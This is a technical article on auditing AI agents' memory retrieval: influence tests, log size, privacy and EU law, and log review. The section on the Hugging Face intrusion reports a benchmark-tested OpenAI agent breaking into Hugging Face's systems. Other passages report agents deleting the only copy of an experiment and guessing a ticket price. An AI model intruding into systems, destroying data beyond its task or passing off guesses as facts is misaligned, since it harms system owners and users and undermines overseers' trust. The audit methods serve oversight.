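How much a retrieved entry influences the agent probably depends largely on the kind of task. The answer to a question about a past conversation is usually only in memory, so the model has to use the entry. A coding agent can often manage without memory, and the one in Xu and colleagues' study solved 328 of the 500 tasks in every run without it. When facts change, the model also has to choose between versions. The same retrieval count is therefore better evidence of influence when an agent answers questions about the past than when it fixes code. Yuan, Su and Yao tested only one model on one benchmark and relied on model judges,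 so their percentages may not hold elsewhere.

### Comparing sessions with and without an entry

An auditor with a large log might try to measure influence by comparing success rates. If the agent succeeds less often when it receives an entry, the entry looks harmful. But the retriever doesn't deliver entries at random. In this invented example, a note about disk faults mostly reaches the agent during hard tasks:

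| Tasks | Success with the note | Success without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

The note is associated with success rates 10 points higher on hard tasks and on easy tasks, but 20 points lower overall. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects both whether the agent retrieves the note and whether it succeeds at the task.

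Wang, Panaganti and Zhou made this kind of comparison in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026). They studied whether an error in one rule tends to reappear in later ones when agents turn past runs into general rules and summaries. They flagged a rule if the agent had received it in at least three test episodes and the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower with the rule than without it. They then checked whether each new rule came from runs in which the agent had a flagged rule in its input. In most of six settings, new rules from such runs were more likely to be flagged than other new rules, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points.

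They call the audit descriptive and point out that some rules may simply come up on harder tasks. That could also produce the link between generations, because a rule that comes up on hard tasks leaves records of hard tasks, and the new rules the agent derives from those records are likely to come up on hard tasks too.

The minimum of three episodes is also very low. Suppose a harmless rule comes up in three episodes, and the agent succeeds half the time with or without it. The rule gets a flag if the agent succeeds in at most one of the three, which happens 50% of the time.

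In a separate test, Wang and colleagues controlled which skills the agent received. It attempted the same 30 tasks with no added skills, with useful skills, and with versions of those skills that contained an incorrect rule, and succeeded in 23%, 40% and 20% of them respectively. Task difficulty therefore can't explain the differences. Compared with having no added skills, the agent completed about five more tasks with the useful skills and about one fewer with the incorrect versions. The drop of one task could easily be chance.

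An auditor who has only a log can reduce confounding by comparing similar tasks, as in the first two rows of the invented table. The auditor can also compare steps where an entry just met the retrieval cutoff with steps where it just missed. The requests in the two groups should be similar, but this comparison requires logged candidates and many near misses. Neither method removes differences that the auditor didn't think to measure. If a query always retrieves the same entries, the log has no steps where that query ran without them to use for comparison.

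### Deleting an entry and running the task again

A more direct test is to remove the entry and see what changes. For an agent that acts on files or servers, the auditor works on a copy of the system:

1. Restore the store, the files and the conversation to their state just before the step in question.
2. Run the agent several times with the entry in place, and count how often it shows the behaviour, such as asking before it deletes anything.
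3. Delete the entry, restore everything else, and let the retriever search again.
4. Run the agent the same number of times and compare the two counts.

The repeats are necessary because an agent's results vary between runs even when nothing is changed. When Xu and colleagues compared pairs of runs without memory on 500 tasks, each run solved about 18 that the other failed. A different result after a single rerun is therefore weak evidence.

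*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made single reruns informative by using questions written for the purpose. Each question had to pass three checks: the answering model couldn't answer it from general knowledge, one particular turn of the conversation supported the answer, and the other turns didn't. The answering model listed the entries it had used. Jia and colleagues then deleted the listed entry, repeated the search and asked the question again. They used this test to train a model that manages memory for conversations.

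If deleting an entry makes a right answer wrong, the entry was necessary for that model and question. If deleting it makes a wrong answer right, the entry was misleading. If nothing changes, the entry may have been irrelevant, or another entry may have supplied the same fact. In 68% of the deletions, the answer changed from right to wrong. Jia and colleagues attribute most of the other 32% to duplicates or near-duplicates in the store. An auditor should therefore delete all versions of a note together before concluding that its content doesn't matter.

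Ordinary questions would need far more reruns. The number required is roughly

$$n \ge \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\, \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 1.645)^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.039^2} \approx 340$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in judging the answers and $\delta$ is the effect of the deletion. The two values of 1.645 set the risk of a false alarm and the risk of missing a real effect at 5% each. With real questions the effect was only about 0.039, partly because other entries often held the same evidence. The special questions have an effect close to 1, which makes them practical, but the results may not carry over to the requests users send.

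Deleting one entry at a time can also miss entries that matter jointly. Suppose two notes give the same warning and the agent needs only one of them. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this by adding the notes in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. Here, whichever note is added first gets all the credit, so each note averages half.

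Ten entries have 1,024 possible combinations, so larger stores need approximations. MemLens, a 2026 system for managing agent memory, uses one. According to Xu and colleagues, it estimates how much each memory contributes to the quality of a small stand-in model's answers, and keeps the most valuable memories. Using a stand-in requires less computation, but the estimates may be wrong for the agent if it uses memory differently from the stand-in.

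### Randomising delivery

Deleting an entry that the retriever never returns leaves the model's input unchanged, so the measured effect is zero however useful the entry would have been. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) found that the retriever never returned 54% of the memories required to answer questions on LongMemEval and 67% on LoCoMo.

Their remedy is to fill a few places in the model's input at random instead of letting the retriever choose them all. If the input has room for six entries, the retriever might choose four, and the other two would be drawn at random from a pool of candidates. The draw sets each candidate's chance of filling one of those two places, so the difficulty of the task can't influence that chance.

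With 90 steps, two random places per step and a pool of 32 entries, there are 180 places to fill, or 5.6 per entry. If each step's draw were independent, about a third of the pool would get fewer than five deliveries. Behnam and Wang instead assign the places in advance, so that every entry gets five or six. The estimated effect of an entry is then a difference between two averages:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in \text{with}} Y_t \;-\; \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t \in \text{without}} Y_t$$

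Here $Y_t$ is the outcome at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of steps with the entry. Suppose the agent succeeds in five of six steps with the entry and 42 of 84 without it. The estimate is 0.83 − 0.50 = 0.33, which suggests a large effect. But six deliveries are too few to measure the effect precisely, and the 95% range runs from about 0.02 to 0.65.

This design distinguished required memories from the rest better than random deletion did. The chance that a required memory scored higher than an unneeded one rose from 54% to 66%, where 50% is no better than guessing. The entire gain came from memories that the retriever had missed. When Behnam and Wang estimated the effect separately for each query, the figure on LoCoMo reached 78%, but the estimates barely predicted effects on other queries. An auditor should therefore report an entry's effect for a particular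 kind of request rather than one score for all purposes.

How to choose the pool is still unresolved. In these experiments, it included the memories known to be relevant, but an auditor of a live agent wouldn't know which ones those are. Three practical rules for choosing a pool found almost none of the relevant memories. Random entries also take up space that better matches could have filled, so some responses may get worse.

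When an audit covers only a few important entries, it is easy to choose which sessions to include in the test. To test whether "ask before deleting files" changes the agent's behaviour, the auditor can deliver it in a random half of the sessions that involve deletion. The auditor should randomize by session rather than by step, because text delivered at one step often stays in the input for later steps. If the rule raises the share of sessions in which the agent asks first from 70% to 90%, about 60 sessions in each half give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% with the same probability would take about 1,250 sessions in each half. Withholding a safety rule from a live agent is risky, so the auditor should run this test on a copy of the server.

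### What a log can support without an experiment

A log can sometimes show that an entry had no effect. If the store affects a run only through searches, and the log covers every search, then an entry that no search returned can't have changed that run. Jia and colleagues confirmed this in their system, where 74.6% of entries never appeared in search results. Deleting them all changed accuracy by 0.1 points, and the model's inputs were identical in the 500 pairs they checked. The log must include searches that the memory system makes for itself, such as those it uses to decide whether to merge a new note with an old one.

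Other claims need more evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The entry reached the model in 40 of 50 steps | A complete retrieval log |
| The entry had no effect on this run | A complete log of all searches, with no result containing the entry |
| The agent used a value from the entry | The log, the full inputs and the tool calls, with no other source for the value |
| The agent would have acted differently without the entry | Repeated runs with and without it |
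| The entry helps with a certain kind of request | Randomised delivery over many such requests |
| An entry that never surfaces would help if it did | Forced or randomised delivery |

If the agent's own lessons rise from 20% of deliveries in September to 50% in October, and the agent also starts skipping tests, the log shows both changes but not whether one caused the other. To find out, an auditor can give the agent October's tasks with September's mix of memories and count how often it still skips the tests.

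## Storage cost and privacy

An auditor needs a record of every step to measure coverage, and also needs the queries and scores to replay old searches. Storing all this costs little unless the log also copies the whole input of every model call. Privacy is usually the harder problem, because anyone who can read a detailed log can learn what people asked the agent and what it had saved about them.

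### The size of a log at a million steps a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million steps a day, with one search per step. Each search delivers five entries, and the log keeps 20 candidates. The remaining assumptions are:

- The session, step and time take 40 bytes.
- A reference to an entry takes 20 bytes (a 16-byte identifier and a 4-byte version number).
- A candidate's score and outcome take another 5 bytes.
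- A query averages 200 bytes, and the software versions and settings take 60.
- An entry averages 500 bytes of text, and the model's whole input averages 20,000 tokens, or about 80,000 bytes.

| Level of detail | Bytes per step | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers only | 40 + 5 × 20 = 140 | 0.14 GB | 51 GB |
| Identifiers, scores and queries | 40 + 60 + 200 + 20 × 25 = 800 | 0.8 GB | 292 GB |
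| The same, with the text of delivered entries | 800 + 5 × 500 = 3,300 | 3.3 GB | 1.2 TB |
| The same, with the model's whole input | 800 + 80,000 = 80,800 | 81 GB | 29 TB |

These figures assume a compact binary format. A text format that repeats the name of every field could easily triple the sizes in the first two rows. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a year's worth of identifiers, scores and queries costs about $6 a month to keep, and a year's worth of whole inputs costs about $590 a month. Services that index logs for searching usually charge much more.

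The third row is larger than necessary because it copies an entry's text at every delivery. If the host saves each version of an entry once and the log refers to it by identifier, 100,000 versions take up only 50 MB.

Whole inputs also contain a lot of repetition. Each request in a session usually includes the conversation so far, so a log of full requests saves the first message again at every step. If each of $T$ steps adds $a$ bytes, the total is

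$$a(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{a\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

For a session of 25 steps, this is 13 times the text the session produced, and for 200 steps it is about 100 times.

*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in eight agent frameworks. In one test, an agent read the same 2 KB status file 200 times. LangGraph, which saved the full message history at every step, left about 323 MB on disk, although the readings totaled only 0.4 MB. Yu and colleagues then stored each repeated block of text once and replaced the copies with references. This made the data from seven frameworks 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and the restored files passed every check.

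A typical task is a poor basis for estimating storage needs. In a working system that prepares supply-chain quotes, the median task left 715 KB of stored data, but a tenth of tasks left 81 MB or more. These totals include checkpoints, debugging data and the agent's own output, so a retrieval log would account for only part of them.

Logging also takes time, though apparently very little. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records the tokens of each model call and the timing of each tool call, and reports that this tracing adds a negligible delay. XPerf doesn't log retrievals specifically, but a retrieval log of identifiers and scores would contain much less data than XPerf's traces.

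### What sampling destroys

A team can reduce log volume by logging only 1% of steps, chosen at random. An entry that reached the model at 50 steps then has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of being missing from the log, as if it had never been delivered. The chance falls to 5% at about 300 deliveries.

Sampling can distort the statistics drastically. Suppose a store has 500 entries and each reached the model exactly 50 times, so coverage is 100% and the Gini coefficient is 0. In a 1% sample, each entry appears 0.5 times on average. Coverage falls to about 40% and the Gini rises to about 0.67, so the auditor would wrongly report that a few entries dominate and most never reach the model. Multiplying every count by 100 doesn't correct either statistic, because the zeros stay at zero and the Gini doesn't change.

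Sampling works much better for entries that reach the model often. If an entry reached the model at 40,000 of a million steps, it should appear about 400 times in the 10,000 logged steps, with a 95% range of 361 to 439. The auditor would estimate that it reached the model at between 3.6% and 4.4% of steps, against a true figure of 4%. The auditor can also still see large shifts between groups of entries. These ranges are calculated as if steps were independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

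Sampling whole sessions instead of single steps lets an auditor follow what the agent did after it received an entry. But if all 50 deliveries of an entry happened in one session, sampling by session raises the chance of missing that entry from 60% to 99%.

A better design logs identifiers at every step and saves the text for a sample:

| Design | Volume per day | Coverage and shares | Text available |
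|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at every step | 81 GB | Exact | All steps |
| Everything, at 1% of steps | 0.81 GB | Coverage far too low; shares reliable only for busy entries | 1% of steps |
| Identifiers at every step, everything at 1% | 0.95 GB | Exact | 1% of steps |

The third design needs only 0.14 GB a day more than the second, and the counts are exact. The host can also save the text of every step of a certain kind, such as those in which the agent deletes files. It should mark those steps, because mixing them with the random sample would make deletions look far more common than they are.

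The auditor still can't replay every past search under the third design, since the log has no query or scores for most steps. Adding them at every step brings the total to about 1.6 GB a day, which few companies would find expensive. A company that leaves queries out of its log is therefore more likely to be doing so for privacy than for cost.

### What a log exposes

Queries are the most obvious risk because they often contain the user's own words. OpenTelemetry warns that the attribute for a model's input messages is likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. The text of memory entries can be just as revealing, and may be about people who have never used the agent, such as a colleague the user complained about.

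*RetrieveMemory Query Logging*, from the memory service GoodMem, gives a similar warning about the service's retrieval logs. These logs can contain user prompts, previews of retrieved text, generated summaries, and the identifiers of memory spaces and API keys. Each record also includes the identifier of the user who made the request.

An application can ask GoodMem to log a single request, or an administrator can set a policy that logs all matching requests. A policy can cover everything or only certain users, keys or memory spaces. The command-line tool warns administrators who choose to log everything, and the documentation's example of such a policy has an end date. A narrow policy exposes fewer people, but a memory that doesn't appear in the log may still have been retrieved by an unlogged request. GoodMem describes its logging as "best effort". If logging fails, the retrieval goes ahead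 and a warning appears in the ordinary server logs, so an auditor has to check those warnings to find gaps in the retrieval log.

Identifiers alone can reveal a lot. Suppose a company's agent answers staff questions from a shared store, and its log contains these invented lines:

| Time | User | Entries delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October, 22:40 | 88 | 310 |
| 6 October, 07:15 | 88 | 310, 311 |
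| 6 October, 13:05 | 88 | 542 |

Anyone with access to the store can look up the three entries, which explain sick pay, long-term sick leave, and how to tell a manager about a diagnosis. Someone who reads both the log and the store can see which subjects user 88 seems to have raised and when, even though the log contains no text and the store contains nothing about this user.

Someone reading the log might also draw the wrong conclusion. Hubs are retrieved for unrelated queries, so the employee may have asked about office hours and received the entry on sick pay. Logging candidates increases both risks, because sensitive entries then appear in the log even when they never reached the model.

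### When a user deletes an entry

Suppose a user tells a personal assistant in March that she is being treated for depression. The assistant saves this, supplies the entry to its model 140 times, and keeps her mornings free in April because of it. In June she deletes the entry. If the log copied the text at every delivery, it still contains 140 copies. If the log holds only identifiers, the text is gone, but nobody can work out later why the assistant kept her mornings free.

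Storing each version's text once, outside the log, makes this conflict easier to manage. The host can then remove the text from every record by deleting one copy, without changing the delivery counts. It can also keep a short label with the entry's type, author and dates, so that an auditor can still assign the 140 deliveries to a group. The label should be broad, such as "user fact", because a label like "health" would preserve part of what the user deleted. An auditor still can't fully explain the old behaviour, because doing so would require the deleted text.

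Deleting a memory entry may leave the same information elsewhere. A logged query such as "find a slot after my therapy session" reveals much of what the entry contained, and the assistant may have written summaries based on the entry. To find those summaries, the host has to record which entries each one came from. The host also has to remove the entry from the dated snapshots and saved embeddings that an auditor needs to detect shifts. Replaying past searches against an edited snapshot may then return different results from the original searches.

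Removing an entry's text from a record breaks the hash chain that protects the log from tampering, so the record should contain only a hash of the text. But that hash remains after the text is deleted, and someone could hash a list of likely sentences ("the user has diabetes", "the user has depression") and look for a match.

The usual defence is a salt, a long random string that the host adds to the text before hashing it. The host stores the salt with the text and deletes both together. After that, nobody can test guesses against the hash. One salt per version of an entry is enough, so all deliveries of that version still share a hash.

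Yu and colleagues point out related risks in storing repeated text only once. If two customers' records have the same unsalted hash, anyone who can see both hashes can tell that the records contain the same text. The host also can't delete a shared copy while another customer's record still refers to it. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping a separate store for each customer, salting hashes wherever a match would be sensitive, and deleting a text once nothing refers to it.

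Storing a short preview alongside a hash can undo the benefit of hashing. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a trace format with optional fields for a SHA-256 hash and a preview of a model's input. A query may be only ten words long, so the preview could easily contain all of it.

### What each safeguard costs

Each safeguard affects the audit statistics differently:

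| Safeguard | Dominance | Coverage | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded entry identifiers | No loss | No loss | Entries can't be matched if the codes change between periods |
| Pseudonyms for users | No loss | No loss | Sessions can't be grouped by person if the pseudonyms change |
| Deletion after 30 days | Recent figures only | Rarely needed entries look silent | No old baseline |
| Restricted access | No loss | No loss | No loss |
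| Minimum of ten people per count | Little loss for busy entries | The total survives, but details of rare entries don't | Small groups disappear |
| Differential privacy | Little loss for busy entries | Rare and silent entries look alike | Only large shifts remain visible |

The host can code the identifiers with a keyed hash, which always gives the same entry the same code but can't be computed without a secret key. An outside auditor can then calculate the Gini coefficient without being able to look up any entry. Someone with the key still has to judge whether a dominant entry is a problem.

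Pseudonyms replace names with codes, but they protect people poorly if the entries or times reveal who they are. For example, user 88 might be identifiable if they often receive a note about being the only accountant in the Lisbon office. Changing the pseudonyms every month limits how long anyone can follow one person, but it also prevents an auditor from shuffling people between two months in a permutation test.

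Short retention is effective because nobody can leak a deleted record. The statistics lose much less if the host first saves each entry's daily retrieval total, which takes at most 2.4 MB a day for 100,000 entries at 24 bytes each. The totals preserve long-term coverage and shares, but not the session data that a permutation test needs. The host can save that data separately as anonymous rows, such as "12 instructions, 20 lessons". In one person's store, daily totals still show which subjects came up on which day, so monthly totals are safer.

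Restricting access to the log can make the figures harder to check, though it doesn't change them. If only the company's staff can query the log, an outside auditor has to trust their totals or watch them run the calculation. GoodMem doesn't yet offer a public interface for reading its logs, so an auditor needs direct access to the database tables. Limiting the auditor to part of the log then depends on the database's own permissions.

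A minimum group size works well for a memory store that many people share. For example, the company might publish an entry's count only if at least ten people received that entry. This rule hides rare entries, which are often the ones that matter for coverage, and subtraction can still reveal some of their counts. If the published total is 1,000 deliveries and the visible entries add up to 996, the hidden entries were delivered four times in total. In a personal store, every entry has only one user, so the rule hides everything.

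Differential privacy protects against subtraction by adding random noise to the counts. The formal guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Here $M$ is the procedure that produces the report, $D$ and $D'$ are two versions of the log that differ only in whether they include one person's records, and $S$ is any set of possible reports. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, including a person makes any result at most 2.7 times as likely, so a reader can learn little from the report about whether that person is in the log.

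The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the largest total change one person can make to the counts. If the report includes at most ten deliveries per person each month, $\Delta$ is 10. With $\varepsilon$ set to 1, the noise is within 30 of zero 95% of the time. This hardly matters for an entry with 4,000 deliveries, but an entry with three can't be reliably told apart from an entry with none. About half of the entries with no deliveries will have a positive count.

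Publishing coverage as a single total works better. Under the same limit, one person can change the number of delivered entries by at most ten, so the same noise is added only once, to the total for the whole store. An error of 30 entries is six percentage points in a store of 500, but only 0.06 points in a store of 50,000. But each extra report weakens the privacy guarantee. By the simplest accounting, 12 monthly reports with $\varepsilon$ set to 1 have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 12 for someone who appears in all of them, which is almost no protection. The method is useless for a personal assistant, because enough noise to hide its only user's data would also make the coverage total meaningless.

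Differential privacy and minimum group sizes suit figures that a company publishes. For internal audits of safety rules, where one missed delivery can matter, restricting access and deleting queries early damage the results less.

### What EU law requires, and from whom

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes remote biometric identification and some hiring systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to finding risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after its release, or to monitoring by its users. This requirement concerns the system's design, so it falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed.

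Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention memory or retrieval. Its only detailed list of what to log applies to remote biometric identification, where the log must include the database searched and the input that led to a match. An agent's retrievals from memory are arguably relevant to finding risks, but the text doesn't settle this. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a research paper offering an unofficial interpretation, argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight.

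The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as those logs are under their control. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change this requirement. A deployer that deletes its retrieval log after 30 days could therefore be in breach if the system is high-risk and generates that log automatically.

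Neither duty applies yet. The amending act published by the Council of the European Union (2026) moves the original date of 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The act cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. A law firm's notice, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), identifies the act as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026 and in force three days later.

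High-risk systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A developer who later adds long-term memory to such a system might lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), already applies, whatever the level of risk. It binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. The controller may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires, and must be able to show that it complies. A company that logs retrievals to audit an agent would therefore have difficulty justifying using those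 logs to monitor how its staff spend their time.

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their personal data erased on several grounds, such as when the controller no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent on which the processing relied. The right doesn't apply where processing is necessary to meet a legal obligation or to deal with legal claims. Once the AI Act's six-month rule applies, it could provide such an exception, but only for logs that the rule covers and only for as long as the deployer has to keep them. A company that chooses to log a low-risk agent's retrievals can't rely on that rule. Under Article 19, the controller must also notify everyone who received the data from it that the data has been erased, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That would include an outside auditor with a copy of the log.

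Whether a log of pseudonyms counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) explains that under *EDPS v SRB*, a ruling by the EU's highest court, pseudonymised data might not count as personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. This might apply to an outside auditor, but not to the company that holds the key to the pseudonyms.

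Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the EU Council agreed to seek a new article on when pseudonymised data are personal data, while leaving the GDPR's definition of personal data unchanged. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports critics' concern that user IDs would then regularly fall outside the GDPR. The change isn't law, and negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now, a company that can link user 88 to a name should treat its log as personal data, even if the log contains only identifiers and times.

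## What reviewers can read and what they miss

Statistics can show that a rule never reached the model, but someone still has to read the rule and the queries to judge whether that mattered. Reading is slow, and a log soon holds far more text than the memory store it covers. People and models also overlook many of the problems in the records they do read.

### How long a store and its log take to read

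In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had an assistant help 50 simulated users with 31 everyday tasks each, at about 2.5 turns per task. They then measured what four memory systems had stored about each user. The reading times below assume six characters per word and 240 words a minute. The last column also assumes that the assistant searched memory once per turn and received five entries each time, or about 390 deliveries per user.

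| System | Entries per user | Average characters per entry | Time to read the store | Time to read every delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 109 | 429 | 32 minutes | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| Full transcript of every turn | 155 | 686 | 1 hour 14 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| Mem0 | 204 | 205 | 29 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Mem-T | 471 | 1,015 | 5 hours 32 minutes | 4 hours 35 minutes |

After only 31 small tasks, the deliveries take longer to read than the store for three of the four systems. The gap widens with use, because every search adds five deliveries but many steps add nothing to the store. An agent that takes 10,000 steps a month and receives five entries of A-Mem's length at each step would produce 248 hours of reading a month. Most of those entries are repeats, so a reviewer who knows the store can read only the query and the identifiers, but at ten seconds a step that still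 takes 28 hours.

Reading only the store is quicker, but it can overestimate what the agent can recall. Ma and colleagues had a model reconstruct facts that users had disclosed, first from the whole store and then from the five entries that the system's own search returned. The model recovered 66% of the facts from Mem0's whole store and 48% through its search. For A-Mem, the figures were 66% and 57%. Reading the whole store can also underestimate recall if the store is too large for the model. Mem-T's store didn't fit in the model's context, and the model recovered only 14% of the facts from it, compared with 47% through search.

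### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The trace it left records its actions rather than memory retrievals, but it shows what happens when a log becomes too long for reviewers to read in full.

Hugging Face's technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), has an accompanying online replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), which contains 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a passage from the report that dates the first action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July. That averages one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days, counting only the actions the company could recover.

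Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about a logging tool, points out that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break to read them all. That is more than seven 40-hour weeks. Reading one action from each cluster would take about two and a half weeks, but the reader might miss the action that mattered. According to Fortune (2026), most of the actions failed and led to nothing further. According to the company's account, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path, and reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical.

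Hugging Face used language models instead. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the models analysed the action log in hours rather than days, and that models had also helped detect the intrusion by sorting security alerts. The disclosure doesn't report how often the models misread an action.

The investigators first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Before an incident, an audit team should check that its model will process logs that contain attack commands.

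### Where to start reading

Reviewers can use coverage statistics to read the most frequently delivered entries first, since an error in one of these has the most chances to mislead the agent. A few entries often account for a large share of deliveries, so reading a small part of a store can cover much of what the model saw. In a store of 500 entries averaging 500 characters, the 50 delivered most often take about 17 minutes to read. Reviewers should also read a few of the queries that retrieved each entry they review.

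The reviewer next reads silent entries with serious consequences, such as prohibitions and corrections. The reviewer needs the labels described earlier to find them among the hundreds of silent notes about finished work. Then the reviewer reads entries whose share of deliveries has changed, alongside the queries from both periods.

Reviewers who follow this order miss an entry that reaches the model only once, at a decisive step. Suppose the build server's memory contains the note "Volume archive-2 is a spare copy", which was true in the spring. By October, archive-2 holds the only copy. The note reaches the model once in 10,000 steps, and the agent deletes the volume. That is one delivery out of 50,000, or 0.002%, far too small a share to put the note among the busiest entries or to register as a shift. The note isn't silent either, so it appears on none of the three lists.

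*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run close to this example. An agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the benchmark scored the run as solved. Across the paper's 2,518 runs, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs where they made a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed their first mistake.

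To find such cases, an auditor can work backwards from the action. Whenever the agent deletes something, makes a payment or sends a message outside the company, a script lists all the memory text in the model's input at that step. The list has to include entries that arrived earlier in the session, because a memory may shape actions many steps later, as Xu and colleagues point out. It should also include entries no longer in the input, because the agent may have made its plan while they were there.

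The script must check what each command would do. According to a Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune, the intruding agent made every destructive cloud request in a test mode that only simulates the result. A script that looked only for the names of dangerous commands would have flagged all of those requests. It would also miss harm that involves none of those commands, such as a wrong figure in a report.

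Reading only the start of a session is risky too. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced chains of errors in agents that write research reports. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run, but Salesforce's agent made over 40% of its errors in the last third.

### How many steps to sample

A random sample can find problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. If a problem is present in a fraction $p$ of steps, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen steps include at least one case is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance,

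$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 1%, this gives 298.1, so the reviewer has to read 299 steps. At two minutes a step, that takes about ten hours. The number barely depends on the size of the log, provided the log is much larger than the sample. It does depend on the reader, because someone who recognises only half of the cases effectively faces a problem that is half as common:

| Share of steps with the problem | Steps needed if the reader recognises every case | Steps needed if the reader recognises half |
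|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The reviewer has to pick steps individually, even though reading whole sessions is easier. Suppose all the bad steps are in 1% of sessions. Reading 12 sessions of 25 steps each covers 300 steps, but the chance of including one of those sessions is only about 11%.

Sampling is also a poor way to find the archive-2 note. The agent received it in only one of 10,000 steps, so a sample of 299 steps has a 3% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require 9,500 steps. For rare events with serious consequences, the reviewer has to read every case that the script finds.

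### How many false flags to expect

Automatic tests produce their own reading. Suppose an auditor tests 5,000 entries for a change in their share of deliveries and flags every p-value below 1%. If nothing has changed, about 50 entries will get a flag by chance:

$$5{,}000 \times 0.01 = 50$$

If 20 entries really have changed and the test detects 80% of them, the list contains 16 real changes and about 50 false ones. About three-quarters of the reviewer's work is wasted, and a reviewer who finds no real changes in the first dozen entries may read the rest less carefully.

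Dividing the threshold by 5,000 would nearly eliminate false flags, but would also hide all except the largest changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common compromise that limits the expected fraction of flags that are false. The auditor sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\, q$$

Here $i$ is the p-value's place in the list, $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the acceptable fraction of false flags. Every entry up to that place gets a flag. With 5,000 entries and $q$ at 10%, the 20th p-value has to be 0.0004 or lower. A permutation test needs at least 2,499 shuffles to produce a p-value that low, and many more to estimate it precisely.

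A simpler remedy is to test the flagged entries again on the following week's log. If the two weeks are independent, each false flag has a 1% chance of recurring, so an average of 0.5 of the 50 false flags would remain. This adds a week's delay, which is acceptable for a gradual shift but not for a deletion rule that has stopped reaching the model.

### What people catch

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how well people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser for them. In the first, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one,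 and only three participants noticed.

In the second study, participants judged finished runs using three kinds of summary, with the full trace also available:

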